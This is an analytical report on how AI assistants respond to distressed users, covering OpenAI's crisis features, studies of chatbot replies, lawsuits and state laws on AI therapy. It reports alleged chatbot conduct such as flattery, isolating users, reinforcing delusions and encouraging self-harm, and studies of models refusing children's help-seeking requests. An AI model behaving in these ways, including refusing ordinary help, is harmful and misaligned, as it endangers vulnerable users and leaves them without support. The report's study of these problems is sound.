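In 2026 OpenAI worked on involving other people when a user may be in danger and on noticing danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult choose a friend or relative in advance as a contact. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to look at the case within an hour. If they agree that the danger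 may be serious, the contact receives a short message that asks them to check in with the user and includes none of the chat.

This is closer to a handoff than displaying a phone number is, and it usually hands the person to a lay helper. Unlike a crisis line worker, the contact may be asleep or not know what to say, although the message links to expert guidance. The feature also works only for people who set it up in advance, which someone with nobody to turn to can't do.

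OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In internal tests of suicide and self-harm cases, the rate of safe replies improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 60%, which would still leave many replies unsafe.

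OpenAI's principles for teenage users, published in December 2025, put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and encourage offline relationships. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the current version, launched in August. This version notifies parents with linked accounts about some high-risk situations, now including signs of eating disorders, and its rules forbid it to use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. In the announcement, OpenAI promises stronger protections around self-harm but does not repeat the 2025 plan to leave prompts about it unanswered.

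### How often assistants refuse

AI assistants seem to rarely refuse to engage at all when adults describe ordinary distress, though there is no good estimate of how often they do. They may refuse more often when someone declares an emergency. John Torous, who directs a digital psychiatry division at Harvard, says in Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that a chatbot usually answers someone in a suicidal crisis with "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". This is one expert's impression, and the quotation is his paraphrase of what chatbots write.

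Tests have more often found replies that are sympathetic but not very useful. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* tested models that are now old. Every reply from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT encouraged the person to seek help, but far fewer gave specific resources such as hotline numbers. ChatGPT always expressed empathy but ranked near the bottom overall because it often didn't offer practical guidance or continue the conversation.

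*Between Help and Harm* (2025) also found that models fell back on formulaic replies and handled indirect signs of danger poorly. In the journal version, Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) concluded that reliability in a crisis depends on safety engineering, not just on a model's size or whether it is openly released. Blanket refusals also miss indirect signs, because a rule that makes an assistant stop when someone mentions suicide does nothing for a person who only hints at it.

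Anthropic also appears to favour engagement. Its study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance treated excessive agreement as a fault, but not giving guidance.

### Deaths, lawsuits and the case for refusing

The main argument for refusing is that an assistant may do harm if it keeps talking. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people who loved him. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) and another legal group filed seven more suits, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without proper testing or safeguards. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

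State governments then took action. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded stronger safeguards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). The next month Kentucky sued Character.AI, which makes customisable chatbot characters, in what Bloomberg Government calls the first chatbot harm case by a state (*Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

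On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

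OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), written when a court combined several of the private suits in California, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out much of what happened.

Some of the case against engagement does not depend on the outcome of these suits. OpenAI accepts that people have used ChatGPT during acute crises, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and that its filters have sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. But the claims that ChatGPT caused particular deaths, or that the company knowingly hid the danger, are allegations. The judge in another family's earlier case against Character.AI let most of the claims proceed, but did not decide whether they were true.

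The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they could win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. When more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, some will die whatever the assistant writes. A transcript in which ChatGPT encouraged a suicide would still show a very serious fault, even if the person would have died anyway.

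Refusing at the first sign of danger would prevent hundreds of increasingly bad replies only if the assistant kept refusing. Refusal also depends on training, and could weaken over a long conversation. In OpenAI's own example of weakening safeguards, a model responds correctly at first and later gives an answer it should have withheld. To prevent this, separate software would have to block the replies or end the conversation, which would also cut off people it had misjudged while they were describing the worst thing in their lives.

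A stronger argument for refusal is that nobody is accountable. If no supervisor will follow up on a conversation, it is reasonable to doubt whether the assistant should begin it. This concern is strongest for suicidal intent and psychosis, and much weaker for someone who has slept badly since a breakup. Even in a crisis, it does not favour a bare refusal, because nobody follows up after a refusal either.

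Much of what the plaintiffs describe is also specific conduct, such as flattery, isolation from other people, pretended compassion and encouragement of self-harm, rather than emotional support in general. A lay programme would dismiss a volunteer for most of these things but would still let other volunteers listen to people in distress.

Companies have a reason to make their assistants refuse that has little to do with users' welfare. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to users. If someone dies after a long conversation with an assistant, their family can take the transcript to court, but few people will connect a death to a two-sentence refusal. The risk of lawsuits therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to avoid harmful replies than to avoid harmful refusals.

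### What practitioners thought of the replies

In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in refusals as well as replies. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed 19 Americans who worked with vulnerable young people: five social workers, five educators, three researchers, two psychologists, two therapists and two advocates. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour.

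The team began with records of real harm to children and used an AI research agent to turn the risks into 100 scenarios with opening messages. They kept 12. In these, a young person:

- wants to leave home secretly with a little brother
- is 14 and wants a birthday present for a 33-year-old boyfriend
- is 12, has little food at home and asks how to take some from a shop
- hopes to have a baby at 14
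- mentions a bad test result, then asks a factual question that suggests a risk of suicide
- doesn't know why their father left
- has constant stomach pain and parents who reject doctors
- can't get their own wages from their mother and stepfather
- wants help for a mother who is using drugs, without involving child protection
- has a friend who won't wake up after taking medication
- has just learned that his girlfriend is pregnant
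- wants the chatbot to be their best friend.

The researchers sent each message to a website that returns answers from two randomly chosen models, repeating this up to five times until they had two clearly different replies. Each practitioner saw two or three scenarios with the replies side by side. They said how they would respond, and whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or about the same.

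In three of the 12 pairs, about leaving home, taking food and having a baby, one reply refused and the other engaged. Practitioners called refusal dismissive and a missed opportunity, and one said it was irresponsible to leave a child with no other connection. Another feared that refusal would teach a lonely student that "you can never reach out for any type of support". Cha and colleagues concluded that safety tests should stop treating refusal as safe by default.

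In all three cases, the models apparently refused because the request looked dangerous, illegal or unsuitable for a child. None of the requests was a plain statement of distress. OpenAI's 2024 rules gave "I can't help with that" as the ideal answer to a request for shoplifting tips. A hungry 12-year-old who asks how to take food from a shop can get the same answer, although the child's main problem is having nothing to eat. A better reply need not help with the theft. One practitioner praised a reply that explained that shoplifting was illegal and then offered other ways to get food.

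All three refusals came from older OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as much as it safely can instead of simply complying or refusing, so newer models may handle such requests better.

The practitioners were just as critical of some replies that did engage. One model cheerfully suggested presents for the 33-year-old and missed the abuse. In the scenario about the bad test result, one practitioner worried that a model had given dangerous information to a child who might be suicidal. Some replies told children to talk to a parent when the parent might be the source of the danger. Others gave a list of steps before finding out what was going on, which professionals in Singapore also disliked in human peer supporters.

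An accurate referral can also fail because its presentation puts children off. Practitioners said that younger children would not read long replies, and that a girl who thinks of her abuser as her boyfriend would not call a hotline with "sexual assault" in its name. They added that telling children school staff must report abuse might frighten them into silence.

They liked replies that named the risk, acknowledged the child's pain, asked questions and left room to say more. They also liked replies that offered a choice of people to turn to, ideally with the most useful first. Several wanted local services as well as a national number, but others worried about a chatbot asking children where they live. One suggested explaining what is available at each age instead of asking how old the child is, which would tailor the advice without collecting personal details.

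A majority thought a chatbot should connect users with people and not try to replace them. One described the best reply as thanking the child, showing basic empathy, encouraging them to tell a trusted adult and giving suitable hotlines. Another would have preferred that none of these conversations happen in ChatGPT, and wanted a specialised system with links to services.

Others accepted chatbots giving some support in the moment, such as breathing exercises, mainly because children will write to them anyway and some have nobody else. One said they would rather a young person had something to help them stay safe than nothing. Cha and colleagues don't say how many held each view.

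The two groups are closer than they may seem, since even the minimal reply begins with thanks and empathy, unlike a cold refusal. They disagree mostly about what the assistant should do if the child writes back. Those who want it to be only a bridge to other help would have it repeat the referral, while those who accept support in the moment would have it keep talking and help the child get through the evening.

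This study is good evidence of what experienced people fear, but weak evidence of the effects of refusals. If the researchers spread the scenarios evenly, practitioners looked at a refusal only about 10 to 14 times in total. The researchers chose the replies for contrast, so the three refusals in 12 pairs can't be used to estimate how often models refuse. Each exchange was a single message and reply, and no young person took part. The practitioners also disagreed. One thought it very dangerous to send a particular child to their mother, while another approved.

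### After a refusal

Cha and colleagues suggest that refusal could become one more barrier for young people who are already reluctant to ask for help. They cite research on help-seeking from 2005 and 2010, which predates modern chatbots. A young person refused by a chatbot may plausibly give up on seeking help, but might equally dismiss the refusal and text a friend.

Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that advises families about technology, worries that a chatbot's support, rather than its refusal, will keep people from human help. It argues that teenagers who find a chatbot reliable for homework may trust it just as much with their mental health, and that the chatbot's empathetic tone can feel helpful while delaying real help. Support and refusal could both have this effect, on different people.

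Few crisis line callers who were not already in treatment followed up on referrals, and this is the closest evidence on behaviour. Platformer points out that users can easily ignore a hotline message from an assistant. Neither shows whether a longer, kinder reply would lead more people to see a professional.

A developer could test this fairly safely with consenting adults who showed no signs of immediate danger. Everyone would get the same referral, but a randomly chosen half would have a supportive conversation first. If that half felt better two weeks later and had talked to other people at least as often as the rest, giving only the brief referral would be hard to defend. If they had discussed their troubles only with the chatbot, Common Sense Media's worry would deserve much more weight.

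## State laws on AI therapy, 2025 and 2026

The law also affects how AI companies choose to answer distressed users. U.S. states license therapists, and since 2025 several have used this power to restrict AI therapy. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### What a licence protects

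A licensing law for therapists usually protects a title and a set of acts. Only people with the credential may use the title, such as "psychologist". Clients can't easily judge a therapist's skill, but the title shows that the therapist has trained and that a state board can discipline them. Nobody without a licence may perform the protected acts, such as diagnosing and treating mental disorders, whatever they call themselves. In California it is already an offence to treat a physical or mental condition without a certificate (California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development, *SB 903*, 2026).

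Read literally, a ban on treating mental conditions could cover much ordinary kindness, so legislators have usually defined treatment narrowly or exempted people such as clergy and peer supporters. Someone who comforts a friend after a breakup claims no title and charges no fee, and the friend knows they are not seeing a clinician. No state could police such conversations. Laws that restricted what clergy tell their congregations, or what authors write about grief, would also run into constitutional protections for religion and speech. These reasons for leaving informal help unregulated would hold even if lay helpers did much worse than professionals.

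### The Illinois act

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, forbids any individual or entity to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through AI. The act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. After a hearing, a state department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the circumstances and the degree of harm.

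Under separate rules, licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and records. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or engage in any form of "therapeutic communication" with clients. AI may draft treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them.

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. It defines peer support as encouragement, understanding and guidance given "without clinical intervention" by people who have lived with a mental health condition or recovered from substance use.

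The act defines therapeutic communication to include offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting. The only prohibition that uses the term applies to licensed professionals, so a therapist in Chicago may not leave a client with a chatbot for reassurance between sessions. The act does not ban all comforting by AI. Whether a general-purpose assistant may reassure a member of the public depends on how the act defines therapy.

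That definition is vague about ordinary comfort. Suppose the person who has hardly slept since a breakup gets a sympathetic reply and a suggestion to get up at the same time each day. The assistant has arguably tried to improve the person's mental health, though it has not diagnosed or treated anything. Yoga teachers also try to improve people's mental health, and legislators can hardly have meant to require them to hold a therapist's licence. The act's statement of purpose refers to people seeking therapy, which also favours a narrow reading. The assistant's developer couldn't rely on the exemption for peer support, since software is not an individual and has no lived experience. The exemption for self-help materials might apply if a court accepted that a conversation can be a material or a resource.

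The act most naturally reads as allowing an assistant to comfort users in Illinois as long as its developer doesn't offer it as therapy. It is less clear whether an assistant could lead someone with depression through eight weeks of structured exercises. The act doesn't specify whether each conversation would be a separate violation. If so, 1,000 conversations could cost a company up to $10 million, and a cautious company might have its assistant refuse all emotional support rather than test the act's definition of therapy in court. The act doesn't require an assistant to refuse such support or to refer anyone to a crisis line.

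The act applies to people as well as AI, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, and its general ban might cover some of the lay helpers with the best evidence behind them. In SUMMIT, which ran partly in Chicago before the act, nurses, midwives and doulas treated depression about as well as experienced therapists did. The only nurses on the act's list of licensed professionals are advanced practice psychiatric nurses, and behavioural activation for depression is hard to describe as support without clinical intervention. Unless another Illinois law authorised these helpers, a service like SUMMIT's might now be unlawful. The act has no exemption for research, though a later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited one for clinical studies.

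### Nevada, Utah and the laws of 2026

Most state laws on AI and mental health forbid companies to present software as a therapist, forbid the use of software to deliver therapy, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to direct users in crisis to help, or combine these rules.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from stating or implying that their AI can provide professional mental health care, and from calling it a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional care if a person provided it. The same section forbids people without a credential to call themselves therapists or counsellors. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $15,000. Companies may still advertise self-help products that don't purport to provide professional care.

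Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" probably excludes general-purpose assistants. Developers now train these assistants to respond to distress, sometimes with clinicians' help, and a lawyer could argue that this amounts to programming them for mental health care. The argument is rather weak, because the ban covers only services that would be professional practice, and mentioning a hotline to someone in distress is not professional practice. If the argument succeeded, Nevada would be penalising companies for making their assistants' replies safer.

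A Utah law of March 2025 allows chatbots to offer mental health support if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them (Quartz, 2026).

Five more states passed laws on AI therapy in 2026. The table draws on the statutes for Illinois and Nevada. For the other states, it draws on legislative summaries and press coverage, mainly *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

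| State | Type of law | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Disclosure | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are software | Signed March 2025 |
| Nevada | Presentation and delivery | No AI that poses as a professional or that a company programmed to provide professional care | July 2025 |
| Illinois | Presentation and delivery | Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy | August 2025 |
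| Tennessee | Presentation | No AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | July 2026 |
| Maine | Delivery | AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice | July 2026 |
| Colorado | Delivery | AI may talk with therapy clients only while the therapist takes part | August 2026 |
| Vermont | Presentation and delivery | Only professionals may provide or advertise mental health services, except in approved research | Enacted June 2026 |
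| Rhode Island | Delivery | Similar to Vermont's | January 2027 |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists every state in the table except Utah, but Tennessee doesn't really belong on that list. Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health* describes Tennessee's law as a ban on AI that presents itself as a qualified professional, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation and a right for individuals to sue. An app that helps people with anxiety and makes clear that it is not a clinician seems to be lawful there.

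Colorado requires unusually close supervision of AI therapy. The Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) allows AI to hold a therapeutic conversation with a client only if the therapist joins in real time. In the Therabot trial, staff monitored the chatbot and stepped in only when they saw a problem. Colorado's rule is safer for the client, but it removes most of the reason for using a chatbot because the therapist has to be there anyway. A second Colorado law, summarised by BillTrack50 (2026), requires chatbot operators to disclose that their service is AI and to report each year on how they respond to crises. The attorney general will publish the reports, which could give researchers information that companies now mostly keep private.

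Vermont's ban has an exception for research. Digital Health Insights (2026) quotes the law as allowing services that are part of a study approved by an ethics or privacy board, so researchers there can run trials to test whether the ban makes sense.

The bans on AI-delivered therapy most restrict the products with the best evidence. Therabot reduced depression in a randomised trial, but a company that sold it to the public in Illinois as therapy would break the law. ChatGPT has much weaker evidence but remains available because OpenAI doesn't sell it as treatment. Someone in Illinois may therefore find it easier to discuss their depression with an unmonitored assistant than with a specialised chatbot that clinicians monitor.

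### Companion chatbots and children

California and New York have concentrated on companion chatbots. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), California defines these as software that gives humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A general-purpose assistant could fit this definition even if its developer never calls it a companion.

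California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human, have a protocol for mental health crises, and protect minors by blocking sexual content and prompting them to take breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon passed a companion chatbot law in March 2026, and Nebraska and Idaho have passed broader conversational AI laws that take effect in July 2027.

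A crisis protocol only works if the software can tell that someone is in crisis. California therefore expects companion chatbots to do something close to detecting mental states, which Illinois forbids therapists from letting AI do. A duty to refer doesn't specify how long the assistant should keep talking, so a company could probably meet it by displaying a hotline number and ending the conversation.

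Hours after signing SB 243 in October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the software wouldn't encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. He worried that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors (Newsday, 2025). That seems right, since no developer can guarantee every reply.

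In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires chatbot companies to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or their parent, may sue.

New York already required companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law for users under 18, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the law lists a dozen "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, has emotions or opinions, or has an actual relationship with them. It may not flatter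 children or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The state attorney general can seek damages or have the chatbot shut down.

The bans on flattery and secrecy address known problems with chatbots, but the ban on chatbots suggesting that they have emotions is harder to apply. If a 15-year-old writes that her parents are divorcing and the assistant replies "I'm so sorry, I'm glad you told me", it has arguably suggested that it has feelings. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company that fears a lawsuit might make its assistant colder with teenagers, though it could instead have the assistant reply "That sounds really hard".

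### The veto of SB 903

California also came close to restricting AI therapy. In April 2026, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 resembled the Illinois act and would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducted it. Amendments narrowed the bill considerably. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), defined psychotherapy as diagnosing or treating a disorder, and no longer included improving someone's mental health. It removed emotional support, reassurance and empathy from the list of therapeutic communications and excluded general wellness guidance. It still allowed AI to advise someone with serious mental health concerns to discuss them with a licensed professional.

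The remaining provisions banned advertising companion chatbots as therapy and set rules for AI in clinical work. A general-purpose assistant that comforted someone after a breakup would have faced much less legal risk than under the Illinois definition. The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

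### Reasons for the laws

Supporters of these laws mostly cite deception, danger and the lack of supervision. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) reports concerns that platforms were deploying chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors and psychologists. Colorado senator Judy Amabile cited the lawsuits over deaths in a statement from the Colorado House Democrats. Joy Alafia, who heads California's association of marriage and family therapists, warned in a release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla that software can miss emotional cues, worsen psychosis or simply validate what a client believes. The evidence on sycophancy and delusions gives this worry some support.

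Some supporters also mention the interests of professionals. One stated aim of the Illinois law is to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Nevada's social workers' association, NASW-NV, says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it led the campaign for that state's law, and objects that AI platforms offered therapy without credentials, oversight or accountability. Therapists gain if the law removes a cheap competitor, which is a reason to check their claims about safety, but the claims could still be true.

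Opponents argue that the laws will leave people without help. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that Nevada could deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. TechNet represents technology companies, which have a financial interest in the outcome. It objected that SB 903 would create a "clinician bottleneck" for screening tools when every Californian county is short of behavioural health workers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*.

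Vaile Wright of the APA takes a position between the two. Wright told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that chatbots grounded in science and monitored by humans could help people before they reach a crisis, but that companies weren't selling such products. If so, patients lose little from a ban today, but they could lose more as better products appear.

### Should software need a licence when lay helpers don't?

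A more basic objection is that these laws seem unfair, because they require a licence for software when lay helpers can offer the same kind of help without one. Volunteers can answer a crisis line after a short course, and trials have found that unlicensed lay counsellors can reduce depression.

This objection is only partly right. Licensing laws generally didn't allow lay helpers to practise psychotherapy either, and Nevada's test for software is whether a person would need a licence to do the same thing. A volunteer who advertised herself as a psychologist would also be breaking the law. The laws treat people and software differently in their exemptions. In Illinois, a person who has recovered from depression may offer a stranger encouragement and guidance as peer support, but software that wrote the same words would be legal only under a different exemption or a narrow definition of therapy.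 The objection is therefore strong against laws that might cover ordinary comfort, but not against bans on posing as a therapist.

Scale is a weaker reason than it seems for regulating AI assistants but not lay helpers. If an assistant and a volunteer each give bad advice in one of every 100 conversations, the assistant does more total harm because it talks with more people, but it also does proportionally more good. The argument for leaving lay helpers unregulated also rests on their being local and answerable.

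Scale matters more for a model because all its users are exposed to the same faults. Suppose each of 1,000 volunteers has a 1% chance of misunderstanding some problem, and each talks with one person who has it. On average, ten people get bad advice. If one model with the same 1% chance talks with all 1,000 people, it will probably advise everyone well, but there is a 1% chance it will advise everyone badly. The average harm is the same, but the worst realistic outcome is about 100 times as bad. This is a good reason to test a model before release, and a single test can protect all its users.

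A friend who lives nearby can notice that someone has stopped eating and come round. But a crisis line volunteer may be hundreds of miles away and know nothing about the caller. A popular self-help book may have millions of readers its author never meets, and Illinois exempts such books. Books do have an advantage over AI assistants, because every reader gets the same text and anyone can inspect it, while an assistant writes something new for each person in private.

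Friends are not formally accountable to anyone, while a volunteer usually has a supervisor. States can sue an AI company, which has far more money to pay damages than a friend or volunteer. Finding out what went wrong is difficult, though, because the user may not realise that the advice was bad and the company may never check. California's audits and its right to sue for harmed children address this problem directly, and neither requires the software to have a licence.

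SB 903 would also have created something close to a licence for software. Normally a professional would have had to review and approve an AI's therapeutic conversations with clients. The bill exempted tools that complied with federal health privacy law and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved or cleared for that use. A developer could have qualified by showing that its product was safe and worked, much as a therapist qualifies through training and examinations. Lay helpers have never had to pass such a test, though each of them reaches far fewer people than an AI product can.

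## Scope of practice and referral for AI assistants

State laws on AI therapy mostly determine who may offer treatment. They don't specify how an assistant should answer someone who is upset but hasn't asked for treatment. Organisations that train volunteers have long faced the same problem. Two of the resulting programmes, psychological first aid and Mental Health First Aid, effectively define a scope of practice for people with no clinical background.

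### First aid for distress

Psychological first aid is brief practical and emotional help for people who have just been through something terrible, such as an earthquake or an attack. The World Health Organization's *Psychological first aid* (2011), a guide for field workers, describes three steps. Helpers first look for danger, urgent needs and people in serious distress. They then ask what the person needs and listen if the person wants to talk. Finally, they link the person with services, information, friends and family.

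According to the guide, helpers should not press people for their story, judge their feelings, make false promises, exaggerate their own skills or act as if they must solve every problem. If they don't know something, they should admit it and offer to find out. They should get more advanced help at once for anyone who has a life-threatening injury, may hurt themselves or someone else, or is too upset to care for themselves or their children.

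An assistant could do most of this in writing. It would do worst at the first step, because it can't see that someone is shaking or that a child is in the room. It also can't sit with a severely distressed person until help comes, and the World Health Organization wants helpers to make sure such people are not left alone.

Psychological first aid is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. According to *The myth of the 1-day training*, the review behind the guide found no direct evidence for formal interventions, so the guide was based partly on expert consensus. *The Effectiveness and Implementation of Psychological First Aid as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Wang, Norman and colleagues, 2024) later found 20 studies. These suggest that it reduces anxiety and helps people function, but the evidence on depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is less convincing. According to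 *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, the programmes ranged from one session to two years. The studies therefore provide little evidence about a single conversation.

*Effectiveness of psychological first aid in infectious disease pandemics*, an overview of three reviews, found no evidence that psychological first aid reduced depression or insomnia. This finding doesn't count heavily against the intervention, because it aims to meet immediate needs and connect people with further care. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* notes that psychological first aid does not aim to reduce symptoms in the long term.

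Mental Health First Aid, a short course developed in Australia in 2000, teaches members of the public to recognise mental health problems and crises, help straight away, and point people to services. Referral is part of the trainees' role from the start, and that role ends when professional help arrives or the crisis passes.

Cochrane's *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health* reviewed 21 trials with 22,604 participants. Only three trials, with 3,939 people, provided data on the training's effect on mental health in the trainees' communities 6 to 12 months later. The odds ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.28), which is compatible with a meaningful benefit, a meaningful harm, or no effect. No trial measured the use of services at that point, and the reviewers found no published data on adverse effects.

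Supporters of the course replied in Pursuit's *Mental health first aid training works* that such criticism could mislead the public about its benefits and put people off valuable training. The course may well make people more knowledgeable and more willing to help, but we don't know whether the people they help end up better off. That outcome is what matters for an assistant, which already has most of the knowledge the course teaches.

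### Why not to press for details

The prohibition on pressing people for their story has better evidence behind it. From the 1980s, many organisations offered "debriefing" after accidents, disasters and crimes. In a typical session, a leader took people through the facts of the event, then their thoughts, then their emotional reactions, and explained that such reactions were normal. Some banks and British police forces made debriefing compulsory.

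*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 15 trials of single debriefing sessions held within a month of a traumatic event and found no evidence that debriefing prevented PTSD. In one trial, the odds of having PTSD 13 months later were 2.51 times as high among people who were debriefed (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). If 10 of every 100 people would have had PTSD without debriefing, about 22 would have it after debriefing.

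A second trial followed 61 accident victims for three years. Among those most distressed at the start, people who had a debriefing session did worse, and the difference had already appeared by four months. That comparison seems to include only about 16 people. The trial with the higher PTSD rate also lost more people from one group than the other, which could have biased its result.

Two newer trials found no benefit or harm from debriefing. One tested it on 1,050 soldiers in groups, which partly answers the objection that researchers had tested debriefing on individuals when its inventors meant it for teams of emergency workers. In the other, with 236 people, symptoms fell over time whether or not people had a session. On balance, debriefing probably does nothing for most people and may harm some of the most distressed. Without a benefit to outweigh it, even a modest chance of harm is a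 good reason not to do it.

An assistant need not change the subject when someone wants to talk about what happened. The trials tested sessions designed to lead people through the event. But an assistant could drift into something similar, because follow-up questions are an easy way to show interest. If someone writes that a stranger attacked them last night, it is useful to ask whether they are safe and whether they are hurt, but not to ask what the attacker did next.

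### What 202 people at high risk reported

First aid guides reflect what experts think people need. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked users instead. They used themes from 230 Reddit posts about AI and distress to write a survey for 202 American adults, all of whom had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In that year, 51.5% had wished they were dead or thought about killing themselves, and 10.4% had stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

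Most of them (71.3%) were already in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), and 53.0% feared judgement or misunderstanding. Fewer cited cost (30.7%) or waiting times (29.2%). Some thought their problem wasn't serious enough for professional help (27.7%), and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that if they were admitted to hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

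The survey listed four reasons about other people and only two about access to care, which probably exaggerates the contrast. The answers still help explain why referrals fail, because a therapist's phone number is little use to someone who already has a therapist and is keeping quiet to spare their family.

Of the participants, 74.8% found their conversations with AI helpful often or very often, and 3.0% found them harmful that often. Yet 54.0% had encountered at least one of three AI behaviours that the researchers classed as facilitating harm: encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging contact with other people, or reinforcing an ungrounded belief. This share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among people with them, and 90.5% among the 21 who had been in a psychiatric hospital.

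The 54.0% includes anyone who got even one dangerous reply in a year, so it doesn't mean that most users got them regularly. How often people used AI was unrelated to severity, so it doesn't explain the rise with severity. People who are more unwell may write things that are easier to answer badly, or may interpret replies differently.

The table covers all 15 behaviours in the survey. The last two columns give the views of people who had encountered each behaviour, and the rest of that group said it depended on the situation.

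| Behaviour | Had met it | AI should do this | AI should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped organise thoughts | 96.5% | 87.1% | 0.5% |
| Was warm and suitably validating | 97.5% | 81.5% | 3.6% |
| Suggested professional or crisis support | 89.1% | 80.3% | 1.7% |
| Suggested a plan or ways of coping | 97.5% | 79.0% | 2.6% |
| Suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer | 85.1% | 73.7% | 2.3% |
| Offered another view or a reality check | 95.0% | 72.3% | 1.0% |
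| Promised confidentiality | 47.5% | 69.9% | 12.9% |
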